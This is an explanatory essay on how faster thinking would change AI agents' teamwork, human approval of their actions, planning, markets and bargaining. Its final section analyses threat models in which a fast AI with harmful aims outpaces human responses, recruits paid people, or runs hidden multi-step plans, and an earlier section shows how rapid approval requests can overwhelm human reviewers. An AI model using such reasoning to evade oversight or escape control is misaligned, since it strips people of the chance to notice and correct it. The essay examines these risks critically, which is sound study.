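Delay can also weaken cooperation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two language-model agents choose every second whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 3 points when both cooperated and 1 when both defected, but an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5. The victim could retaliate at once when there was no delay. With a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, the agents exploited each other much more, although nobody had suggested it to them. Cooperation partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds, apparently because retaliation came too late to keep a cycle of revenge going. The recovery may depend on the agents' personalities, since the researchers had made them very agreeable. The researchers also ran only ten trials at each delay.

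In that game, a five-second delay lasted for five decisions. For an agent that decided every millisecond, a delay of only five milliseconds would last as many decisions, and a signal takes that long to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre.

### Partners with different speeds

Hanson expects an em's speed to depend on its job and on whom it talks to. He disagrees with Henson, who assumed that people who could speed up their minds would run them as fast as possible because quick thinking is attractive. Ems who often talk to each other would benefit from thinking at the same speed, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster at a few common values, each about eight times the next slower one. Ems who work with people would run at close to human speed.

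Two ems from different clusters could still talk if one of them changed speed. Suppose one runs at k = 8 and the other at k = 64, and they need ten subjective minutes together. If the faster em slows down, the meeting takes 75 seconds of wall-clock time, and the faster em gives up the 80 minutes of thinking it could have done at full speed. If the slower em moves to faster hardware, the meeting takes about 9 seconds and the faster em loses no extra time, but someone has to pay for the hardware.

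Hanson expects managers to be among the fastest ems, because a manager who thinks faster can keep track of more people. In a talk, he described a company with 256 workers in teams of four. It would normally need 64 team leaders, 16 managers above them, 4 above those, and a chief executive. One boss running 21 times as fast as everyone else could do the work of the 21 people above the team leaders and deal with all 64 leaders directly. Information would no longer pass through several layers, and the boss would not have to explain decisions to other senior managers.

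Hanson thinks the same arrangement could go much further where coordination matters most. A single very fast em might fill the top thousand management jobs in a large organisation, or write all the parts of a complicated program. It would probably be less suited to each job than a specialist, and it would lose time switching between jobs. Whether this is worthwhile also depends on the price of speed. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, the fast boss costs as much as the 21 managers. If cost rises as steeply as today's prices for fast language models suggest, the boss costs about ten times as much.

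People who discussed the talk online asked why the workers should stay slow. Sixteen workers, four team leaders and a chief executive, all running at 16 times the original speed, could do the same amount of work. That company would have 21 minds to coordinate instead of 321 and would need less memory to store them. Hanson replied that faster ems have to live closer together, where space is more expensive, and that most tasks gain little from being finished early. Another participant suggested the company might need 256 different skills, for example to translate a book into 256 languages. The objection is strong when the workers are interchangeable, but weaker when each knows something the others don't.

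Another critic doubted that ems would need companies. If workers can be copied freely, the critic argued, copies can do all the parts of a job that can be split up, and the rest has to be done in order anyway. Someone replied with the example of 50 researchers trying to improve how robots recognise objects. Each builds on their own earlier results, but somebody still has to decide which projects deserve more resources and pass findings between researchers.

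### One fast worker or fifty ordinary ones

The discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary AI companies put a number on the cost of coordination. One contributor supposed that the value of extra workers rises as their number to the power of 0.4:

equivalent gain in speed = (number of workers)^0.4

With an exponent of 0.4, fifty times as many workers would be worth only about a fivefold increase in everyone's speed. To match a fiftyfold increase in speed, a company would need nearly 18,000 times as many workers. The contributor called 0.4 about the harshest penalty they had heard of and thought it came from studies of software engineering. With a milder exponent of 0.7, fifty times as many workers would be worth about a fifteenfold increase in speed.

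One reason for the penalty is that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Five people make 10 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Teams also repeat work. Another contributor to the discussion suggested that a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times each. A single worker who thinks 50 times faster avoids both problems but still has to wait for experiments.

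Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, describe two costs that can make a team of AI agents slower than one agent. Each worker has to find out things that the agent in charge already knows, and somebody has to fix the places where the workers' results don't fit together. So

team's time = slowest worker's time + time to relearn the context + time to reconcile the results

Suppose a job has four parts that take ten minutes each. One agent needs 40 minutes. Four agents working in parallel need 42 if they spend 12 minutes relearning the context and 20 reconciling their results. One agent that thinks four times as fast (k = 4) needs only ten, because it has no context to relearn or separate results to reconcile.

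Better organisation can reduce both problems. In Lin and colleagues' system, each worker starts from a copy of the lead agent's conversation, which includes the decisions made so far. The lead agent also writes down shared rules, such as how to name things, before the others begin. On nine tasks, the system finished 2.6 times faster on average than Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Human teams can't copy a colleague's memory, so a penalty measured on human programmers may overstate the penalty for AI agents.

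### Experiments with teams of AI agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on sets of 20 small programming tasks. With tasks assigned in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents divided the work among themselves, the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. The agents overwrote each other's files, started tasks before the ones they depended on were finished, and spent whole rounds sending messages without completing anything.

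Even with tasks assigned in advance, the speedup depended on how many tasks the agents could do at the same time. When most tasks had to be done in order, teams were on average only 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens. Fixed assignments also left agents waiting for the slowest member. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average one was 2.64 seconds per round, compared with 1.42 when agents could pick up each other's unfinished work. If one member of a team with fixed assignments became a thousand times faster, it would spend most of its time waiting for the others.

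Teams can also do worse work than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same computing budget. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, for instance, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Teams could do better on financial analysis, where agents could look into different sources separately, and the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent.

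Studies of programming show similar results. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents that each added one feature to a program succeeded less often than one agent that added both. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) reports that agents working on closely connected files keep stopping to ask each other questions. One parallel system it tested was 1.56 times as efficient as a single agent but cost 60% more. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), program quality depended more on how much the agents checked their work than on how many agents there were.

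None of these studies changed the agents' thinking speed. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One player sees a bomb covered in puzzles, the other has the manual, and they have to talk to each other to defuse it before a timer runs out. None of the five models tested defused any of ten bombs in real time, while pairs of people defused 2.8 on average.

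Parekh and colleagues then made bombs with only one puzzle and ran them both in real time and with the clock stopped while the models wrote. Pairs of the same model solved 9.5% of the bombs in real time and 24.4% with the clock stopped. Unlimited speed therefore more than doubled their success rate, but they still failed to solve about three quarters of the bombs. A truly fast agent might do better, because it could use long private reasoning, which took the models about a minute per turn and was turned off in these tests.

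Many of the remaining failures came from misunderstandings. Two models called one symbol a "smiley face", and another called it a "magnet". When a question about a picture could refer to more than one thing, the models noticed only 7.3% of the time. On the larger bombs, stopping the clock raised the share of failures caused by too many mistakes from 34% to half, because fewer pairs ran out of time.

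Having a partner was not always the problem, though. A single agent with both the bomb and the manual solved 25.1% of the one-puzzle bombs, hardly more than two copies of the same model did. The average for all pairs, including pairs of different models, was 20.9%. The models tested date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may communicate better.

*ROAR* (2026) also found that real-time play in a shooting game lowered every model's average score, and that tasks requiring cooperation were particularly sensitive to late decisions. An agent that thinks faster can avoid deciding late, but it can't make its teammates decide sooner.

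### Waiting for a person

Many AI agents work for someone who gives them instructions and approves risky steps, such as deleting files. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Waiting for the developer's next message took up 92.3% of the total time and the model's writing took up 3.3%, so a model that wrote instantly would have saved only 3.3% of the time.

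Much of the waiting happened while people were at lunch or asleep. When Zhu and colleagues capped each gap at an hour, the developers' share of the time fell to 64.3% and the model's rose to 14.5%. With those shares, a session would run about 1.17 times as fast if the model wrote instantly. Within a single request, where the agent works without the developer, writing took 41% of the time, so instant writing could make the request up to 1.7 times as fast.

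The median wait for a developer was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. At k = 1,000, those are 23 hours and two weeks of subjective time. Most of these waits were for a new instruction, and the records don't measure approvals separately. Codex's commands usually took about 0.13 seconds beyond the time spent running them, but for one command in a hundred the extra time was 10 seconds or more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain some of these delays.

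People respond sooner when they are watching. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports times for people who supervised an agent on websites and stepped in when necessary. On standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and the person for 23.9. If the agent's time fell to zero and the person's stayed the same, the task would finish about five times faster.

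People often lose little time waiting for the agent. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI output. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Many customers therefore have little reason to pay for more speed unless it also improves the answers.

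A fast agent can also ask for more approvals than a person can give. Suppose an agent that works at human speed needs one approval every half hour, and a person takes 1.4 minutes to consider each request. At k = 1,000, the agent would need an approval every 1.8 seconds, and the person could consider only about one request in 47. The agent would have to wait most of the time, or the person would have to approve requests without looking closely.

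*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. More than half of all the developers said they would give agents more freedom if the agents' actions were limited, visible or easy to undo.

An agent can wait less if it groups its requests, asks before it needs the answer, and does work it can undo in the meantime. With hours of subjective time to prepare, it could also explain each request so clearly that the person decides in ten seconds instead of 84. The person would still fall behind if a request arrived every 1.8 seconds. They could approve a class of actions in advance, such as any change to a test copy of a program, but then they would have to judge the risks before seeing what the agent wanted to do.

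## How would a faster agent plan and compete differently?

An agent that can't speed up its partners can still decide how to use its own time, and its most basic decision is when to stop thinking and act. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied this problem in the late 1980s and defined the value of a computation as how much it is expected to improve a decision, minus what the agent loses by taking the time to do it.

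A thought improves a decision only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent's best option looks worth 5 points and a second looks worth 4. More thought about the second option has a 20% chance of showing that it is really worth 8, and an 80% chance of showing that it is worth 3. The agent would switch only if the option turned out to be worth 8, so the thought adds 0.2 × (8 − 5), or 0.6 points, on average. The thought is worthwhile if the delay loses fewer points than that. At k = 1,000, the delay loses a thousandth as many points, so many thoughts that a slow agent should skip become worthwhile.

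Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* turned this into a rule for playing games. The program keeps doing whichever computation has the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then makes the move that looks best. At Othello, it won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six half-moves ahead. It examined about 76,000 positions, while the standard program examined 4.6 million, so choosing well saved about as many steps as a k of 60 would have. However, eight games are a small sample, and the count leaves out the work of choosing which positions to examine.

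Estimating the value of one computation at a time has a weakness. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, show that it makes an agent stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change a decision. They also prove a limit on how much thinking the best possible rule would do:

average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / cost of one computation

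The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would do, on average, if it knew exactly what each option was worth. Hay and colleagues give a stricter limit on how much to think when choosing between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one that the agent can simulate. If the familiar option succeeds half the time and a success is worth one point, the agent should run at most 0.25/c − 3 simulations, where c is the number of points lost to delay per simulation. If each simulation takes a second and each second of delay loses 0.01 points, the limit is 22 simulations, or 22 seconds. For an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000), the limit rises to 24,997 simulations, which take 25 seconds. The faster agent therefore has reason to run up to about a thousand times as many simulations, though its time limit is only three seconds longer.

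### A model of the best time to stop

A simple model, made up for illustration, shows when a faster agent should act sooner and when it should think more. Suppose delay costs c points per second, and t seconds of thought improve a decision by a × ln(1 + kt) points, where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much thought matters. After the first moments, each doubling of thought adds about the same amount. The agent should stop when another second of thought would add no more than it costs, which happens when ak/(1 + kt) = c. So

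best thinking time = a/c − 1/k

Now suppose instead that the returns level off, so that t seconds of thought add a × (1 − e^(−kt)) points and can never add more than a. Then

best thinking time = ln(ak/c) / k

The table uses a = 10 and c = 1. The gains don't include the cost of the delay.

| k | Steady gain per doubling: thinking time | Gain from thought | Returns that level off: thinking time | Gain from thought |
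|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 seconds | 23 points | 2.3 seconds | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 9.9 seconds | 46 points | 0.46 seconds | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 92 points | 0.009 seconds | 10.0 points |

When each doubling keeps helping, an agent sped up a thousandfold thinks for one second longer and gains four times as much from thinking. When returns level off, the agent answers almost at once. Its decision improves by only one point, but it avoids losing more than two points to delay. Measured gains for chess engines and language models fall between these cases, holding steady at first and shrinking later.

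A very slow agent shouldn't think at all. If ak is less than c, even the first moment of thought loses more than it gains. With the table's values, this happens when k is below 0.1. A modest speedup could therefore make an agent deliberate where it used to act without thinking.

The model also includes no penalty for thinking other than delay. If the computing for each subjective second subtracts m points, the best time to stop in the steady-gain case becomes a/(c + mk) − 1/k. With m = 0.01, the agent at k = 1,000 should stop after 0.9 seconds instead of 10. At any speed, it should think about this decision for no more than a/m, or 1,000, subjective seconds.

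Real agents have to guess how much more thinking will change their results. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that people give up on hard problems where reasoning models keep going, and suggests that people sometimes fail quickly because they judge that more work isn't worth the effort. But Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found that reasoning models have an implicit signal of when to stop, which the usual way of generating their text obscures. A faster agent loses less time when it overthinks, but speed doesn't help if the extra thought makes the answer worse.

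### Thinking without a known deadline

An agent often doesn't know how long it has to think. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time for each one and sometimes very little. Dean and Boddy proposed using what they called anytime algorithms, which give some answer whenever they are interrupted and tend to give better ones the longer they run. When several objects are in view, the robot spends each moment on the one whose answer would improve most.

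An anytime algorithm benefits from every increase in speed, unlike the planning agent in the real-time games, which gained little until it could finish its plans in time.

The computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein, who worked on the problem with Russell, also studied methods that must be given a time limit before they start. An agent can make such a method interruptible by running it for one second, then two, then four, and so on, and keeping the latest finished answer. After the first second, that answer always comes from a run that lasted at least a quarter of the elapsed time. An agent with a k of 4 can therefore do as well without knowing the deadline as a normal agent that knows it from the start.

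### What a fast agent would do differently

A fast agent can compare more options, but the benefit of adding more soon shrinks. If the values of possible plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 plans is about 15 points above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 38 points above. A thousand times as many plans gives two and a half times the advantage, assuming the agent can tell which plan is best. At some point, checking the best plans for mistakes helps more than generating new ones.

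Faster thinking lets an agent prepare more contingency plans, but it also reduces the need to prepare them. A shipping company that takes two hours to work out new routes when a port closes needs to plan for closures in advance. A fast agent could plan for hundreds of closures, but at k = 1,000 it could also do the two hours of planning in about seven seconds, so it may be better to wait and see which port closes. It would still need to prepare for physical delays, for example by keeping a spare ship nearby, and to plan in advance any response that has to start within a second or two.

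How far ahead an agent should plan depends on how soon it gets feedback. A programmer who thinks for ten minutes between one-second tests can run about six tests an hour. An agent with a k of 1,000 that works the same way can run 2,250. It has little reason to plan a hundred steps ahead, because it can take one step and look at the result. But if each test takes a month, the agent has 82 subjective years between results, so it makes sense to plan each test very carefully.

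Even the one-second test is slow for the agent, lasting 17 subjective minutes, during which it can work on something else. The agent runs 2,250 tests an hour, but only 2.25 per subjective hour, compared with the programmer's six. A fast agent would therefore act more often by the clock than a person does, but think more before each action.

A faster agent would also prefer jobs done on computers. Suppose a person can earn $100 an hour at either of two jobs, where the first is 99% thinking and the second is half thinking and half physical work. By Amdahl's law, an agent with a k of 1,000 does the first job about 91 times as fast as the person and the second about twice as fast. If pay depends on output, the agent earns about $9,100 an hour at the first job and $200 at the second. It would do better to take the first job and pay for people or machines to do any physical work it needs. If many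 such agents did the same, the pay for computer work would probably fall, and access to laboratories and factories would become more valuable.

### Moving after a slower rival

Speed can also change the order in which rivals move. Suppose an attacker chooses one of two servers to break into, and a defender can protect only one. If they choose at the same time and neither can predict the other, each wins half the time. If the defender is fast enough to see which server the attacker has chosen and protect it before the attacker can do any damage or switch targets, the defender always wins, even if it is no cleverer than the attacker.

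Moving second can be worse than moving first. Suppose two coffee chains are considering a town that can support one café. A chain that opens alone earns 5, and if both open, each loses 2. Once the slower chain has signed a lease it can't cancel, the faster chain does best to stay away, however quickly it noticed the lease. It would have done better to sign first. Speed is most useful when it lets an agent choose whether to move first or second. But signing a lease also requires a landlord, who acts at human speed.

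Fast responses can also discourage a rival from competing. A shop that cuts a price from $10 to $9 gains customers until its rival does the same. The cut may pay if the rival takes a week to respond, but if the rival's software matches it within a second, both shops earn less. The first shop therefore has little reason to cut, and customers keep paying $10. The same effect made the agents in Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata's experiment cooperate better when they could retaliate at once.

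A slower rival can protect itself by hiding its choices. In a sealed-bid auction, nobody can respond to another bid, so speed only helps an agent prepare better. Taking turns also limits the advantage of speed, since a chess player with a k of a million still gets one move for each of the opponent's.

### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, gave the best-known account of speed in conflict. He described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the OODA loop. Orienting means using experience and expectations to make sense of what one has observed. A side that goes through the cycle faster can change the situation before its opponent has finished responding to it. The opponent then acts on an outdated picture and becomes increasingly confused.

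Boyd drew on air combat in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb the American F-86 and outperform it in some other ways, but the F-86 gave its pilot a better view and had powered controls that let it switch quickly between manoeuvres. Boyd thought this helped explain why American pilots won so many fights. Many of them were also better trained than their opponents, so the record doesn't show how much the quicker controls contributed.

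Historians and soldiers have criticised the loop. Armies don't follow the four steps in order, since they observe and act at the same time. The aviation historian Michael Hankins has argued that the idea is so vague that supporters and critics can interpret it however they like. Boyd's defenders reply that the popular version overstates the importance of speed and that Boyd cared most about orientation. If they are right, a commander who misunderstands the battle gains little from going through the loop faster, and may respond to every feint.

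Faster thinking also shortens only the decision step of the loop. Suppose a pilot takes half a second to see a change and one second to decide, and the aircraft takes two seconds to respond. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would cut the total from 3.5 seconds to about 2.5, making the whole loop only 1.4 times as fast. The gain could be much larger in a contest between two programs, where observing and acting can take milliseconds.

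### High-frequency trading

Financial markets provide the best measurements of competition over speed. Trading firms post prices at which they will buy or sell a share. When public news changes what the share is worth, other firms race to trade at the old prices before the posting firms can cancel them, which traders call sniping. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this on exchanges handling orders one at a time in order of arrival, so that somebody wins the race even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and has the same equipment.

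Ordinary trading records don't show the losers of these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. It found about 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, and these races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, about the time light takes to travel one or two kilometres through optical fibre.

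A tiny lead therefore matters far more in a trading race than in chess. If doubling a chess engine's speed adds 100 rating points, a 5% increase adds about 7 and raises its expected score against its former self from 0.50 to 0.51. A trading firm that responds in 95 microseconds beats one that takes 100 nearly every time. Small random delays inside the exchange limit this advantage. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's.

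There is no time for much reasoning in such a race. OpenAI's Ultrafast service would produce less than a hundredth of a token in 10 microseconds. The firms therefore decide in advance how to respond to each kind of news, and some build the rules directly into hardware. Aquilina and colleagues define these opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that taking them is mainly a contest of speed. But when the right trade is hard to identify, a fast but poor decision can lose money, as the smaller model did in Kang and colleagues' trading simulation.

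The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money within a second. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total is roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82% of the races. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2018) found that differences in relative speed explained much of the difference in trading firms' performance. Firms that moved up the speed rankings after upgrading their connections to the exchange then performed better, which suggests that speed itself helped.

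A firm keeps this advantage only until its rivals catch up. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year, and faster equipment costs $4 million. If neither buys it, each wins half the races and earns $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm earns $6 million and the other earns nothing. Each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does. But if both buy, each still wins half the races and earns only $1 million.

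Budish and colleagues found that competition had raised the speed a firm needed to take the opportunities but hadn't made them smaller or rarer. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in cryptocurrency markets. It examined trades that converted one currency into another through a third because that was briefly cheaper than a direct exchange, and identified 402 million likely cases on the exchange Binance between 2017 and 2023. Their total profit was $31.2 million, or about 8 cents each. Over the years, the trades became faster and the price gaps shrank. Nemmi and colleagues think that competition probably explains the faster trades and that the shrinking gaps may mean the market was maturing.

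Exchanges can change their rules to make small leads in speed worth less. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and processing them together at one price. A lead of 10 microseconds would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the period, which would happen about one time in 10,000. Firms would have to compete on price the rest of the time. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending races to trade first would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

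Arbitrum, a network that processes cryptocurrency transactions, sells the head start instead. Every minute, traders bid for the right to have their transactions processed 200 milliseconds ahead of everyone else's. Before the auctions, many traders sent several copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, found that after the auctions began, duplicates fell and Arbitrum's revenue rose, compared with similar networks. Speed still gave an advantage, since traders without the head start failed more often when they competed for the same opportunity.

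### Bargaining

Hanson claims that the more important a negotiation or argument is, the more one side can gain by out-thinking the other, which is one of his reasons for expecting leaders to have fast minds. Suppose better preparation wins a negotiator an extra 2% of the money at stake. That is $20 on a $1,000 deal and $20,000 on a $1 million deal, so a fast mind that costs an extra $500 is worth hiring only for the larger deal. If both sides hire one, the extra 2% may disappear, as the advantage did for the trading firms. Both sides could still benefit if the fast negotiators found terms that suited them both better.

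A theory by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows how time affects the split. In his 1982 model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and each would rather have its share sooner. Let δ₁ be the fraction of a payment's value that side 1 still gets if it has to wait until its own next offer, and δ₂ the same for side 2. Each side offers the other exactly what waiting would be worth, so the other accepts at once. If side 1 keeps x when it makes the offer and side 2 keeps y when it does, then 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, which gives

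share of side 1, making the first offer = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both fractions are 0.9, side 1 gets 53%. If side 1 is less patient and its fraction is 0.5, it gets only 18%.

In Rubinstein's basic version, both sides take equally long to make a counteroffer. A fast agent might need much less time, which makes it cheap for the agent to refuse an offer. If r is the rate at which each side discounts the future by the clock, and d is the time it needs to make a counteroffer, then for short delays

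share of side 1 ≈ r₂d₂ / (r₁d₁ + r₂d₂)

The table gives the share of an agent with a k of 1,000 bargaining with a person.

| How the agent discounts the future | Both take equally long to counter | The agent counters 1,000 times sooner |
|---|---|---|
| By clock time, at the person's rate | 50% | 99.9% |
| By subjective time, so 1,000 times as steeply | 0.1% | 50% |

If a fast agent can make counteroffers immediately and is as patient as the person over the same amount of clock time, it gets nearly everything in a negotiation. If it is instead as impatient over a subjective year as a person is over a calendar year, its impatience cancels out the advantage of replying quickly. Both results depend on perfectly rational bargainers who know how patient the other side is. Real people often reject offers that seem unfair. A person could also make one final offer and stop reading replies, making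 the agent's quick counteroffers useless.

### Would a fast mind be impatient?

Cannell, who argued that fast minds would form separate cultures, also doubted that they would travel to other stars, because the trip would take so long in subjective time. Discounting by subjective time would make an agent short-sighted. A person who values money 5% less for each year of delay would regard $1 million next year as worth $950,000 now. An agent with a k of 1,000 that discounted each subjective year at the same rate would value that $1 million at less than a trillionth of a cent.

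One of Cannell's readers objected that an agent's patience should depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict, rather than on how much it can think. Cannell largely agreed, but found it hard to show that this would be true of most agents. Others pointed out that an AI system whose goal takes a century to achieve has no reason to abandon that goal just because it can do a lot of thinking in that time.

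How a faster agent treats waiting may depend on what kind of mind it has. An emulated human would probably find a thousand subjective years of waiting hard to bear unless it slowed down or paused. A designer could give an AI agent a goal that counts only clock time, but the agent might still hurry if waiting meant missing good opportunities. For example, if investments doubled in value every month, a dollar today would be worth $4,096 in a year, so delay would be expensive for slow and fast investors alike.

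The risk of being replaced has a similar effect. If an agent has a 50% chance of being shut down in any six-month period, and cares only about results it is there to use, it should count a benefit a year away at a quarter of its value, whether its k is 1 or 1,000.

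## Would speed alone make an AI dangerous?

A fast agent can sometimes respond to a slower rival before the rival has finished deciding what to do. Some people who worry about AI think that a large enough advantage of this kind could lead to catastrophe, even if the AI were no cleverer than a person. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI systems will think far faster than people.
2. A mind that thinks far faster can plan, adapt and act between one human decision and the next.
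3. People could therefore lose the ability to notice what it is doing and respond in time.

The argument also needs the often unstated premise that the AI has harmful aims or works for someone who does. If a very fast AI wanted to help, its speed would make it more useful.

### Two versions of the argument

The AI researcher Andrew Critch begins his explanation of AI risk with a slow-motion film, shot from a train arriving at a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. He asks the viewer to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people, which would give them ten million subjective years in one year. Compared with them, people would be almost as still as plants, and Critch points out that human civilisation shows little regard for plants. He adopted this approach after spending about twelve years trying to explain the risks to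 people inside and outside universities. They often asked for a story of how things could go wrong, but when he told one, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying until he told another.

Critch reports trying the argument on about 30 people, about 15 of whom saw the film. Everyone in the group seemed more thoughtful after the comparison with plants, and those who saw the film seemed to spend considerably longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. These are one person's impressions of how persuasive the film is, and they don't show whether the argument is right.

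One reader also estimated from the frame rates that the film was slowed down about 26 times, not 100 times as Critch had described. If that is correct, people look nearly motionless even to an observer with a k of 26. Looking motionless doesn't make them helpless, since they may have set an alarm beforehand.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more cautious number in If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while by their figures even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. They allow for a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike:

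1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

A machine built this way could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The calculation illustrates what physics allows with circuits designed for the purpose. Today's language models take tens of millions of clock ticks to produce each token, so the calculation is little help in predicting how fast the next few generations will run.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to think better as well as faster, so their argument doesn't rely on speed alone. But they argue that being far ahead in one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage. They compare this to the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other societies without having better brains. However, thousands of local allies fought beside Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. The example is therefore a closer match for an AI that can recruit people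 than for one that has only speed.

### Is a factor of a hundred enough?

Several of Critch's readers thought a factor of ten million was implausible. One pointed out that recognising objects in video at 60 frames a second is already hard for modern hardware, even with models much smaller than the ones people worry about. The same reader thought a factor of 100 was entirely plausible and that the argument mostly still worked. Another suggested that only the most urgent reasoning has to be fast. A fly can dodge a hand with a tiny brain, and an AI could similarly train a small, fast network for emergencies and use a slower one for everything else.

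Whether 100 is enough depends on how quickly people respond:

subjective head start = k × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose an AI with a k of 100 starts doing something harmful at 6 p.m. on Friday, and nobody checks on it until 9 a.m. on Monday. It gets 6,300 subjective hours, or about three years of full-time work. If an alarm goes off immediately and someone disconnects the system within five minutes, it gets about eight subjective hours. Cutting the response time from eight hours to five minutes reduces the AI's head start as much as dividing k by 96 would. People can often shorten their own response time, even though they can't do much about the speed of a rival's AI.

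### Slow machines and hired people

Thinking faster doesn't make machines move faster. One of Critch's critics gave the example of a military drone that needs an operator's confirmation before it fires. Giving an AI full control would remove that wait, but the drone would fly no faster. Another participant in the discussion found this more worrying than reassuring. If waiting for people slows a system down, AI systems that need people less will have a competitive advantage, and so will organisations that leave more decisions to AI. Competition could gradually remove the delays that now give people a chance to step in.

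An AI could also pay people to do what it can't. Critch's readers imagined one that earned money from many online jobs at once, set up companies, and sent employees to do tasks that needed a human body. It could hold thousands of phone calls at once. The critic accepted that this would be an advantage over a human schemer, but thought the story still depended on too many people and left out the steps between having employees and causing a catastrophe.

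The critic seems right about schemes that depend on employees. Employees work at human speed, and any of them might become suspicious and tell someone. A plan that needs hundreds of them would probably take months, however quickly the AI thought of it. Speed would help the AI organise the work, but it wouldn't prevent other people from finding out in that time. Software has few of these delays, so speed is more likely to cause trouble on computer networks.

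### A rival with four days a year

A fast planner also needs information, and finding out what an opponent intends can be slow and difficult. Some of Critch's critics thought this greatly reduced the value of speed. One reader replied with a thought experiment in which two countries are at war, or two companies are competing, but one side gets only four days a year. In return, that side gets a perfectly secure room for discussing its decisions. The room would hardly make up for the lost time.

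Four days a year corresponds to a k of about 91, so the comparison is a fair test of the more modest speedup. But it assumes the slow side stops both thinking and acting for the other 361 days. Its guards, alarms and automatic defences would keep working. People could use their four days to write rules for the rest of the year, as high-frequency trading firms do for breaking news. The fast side would still have the advantage whenever something happened that the rules didn't cover.

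Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to fix. An agent that sees the result of each step may be able to correct an ordinary mistake, but it can't make people forget what they have noticed. If each step of a hidden plan has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, and the chances are independent, a 20-step plan has only a 36% chance of staying hidden to the end.

### Where the harmful aims come from

The danger of a fast AI has to come partly from what it is trying to do, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic far faster than anyone and is harmless. In Critch's scenario, AI systems might take people apart for their carbon without hating them, much as people clear plants from a field. One reader objected that there are easier sources of carbon, and that an AI might take more interest in the only species known to have created an AI. But an AI that didn't care about people could still harm them while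 pursuing something else. Speed doesn't determine whether future systems will care about people, which depends on how developers build and train them.

Another reader thought the film could mislead people by suggesting that an AI would be like a person, only faster. They might then overlook that it could have quite different goals. The reader preferred to explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek power, since that directly addresses the missing premise.

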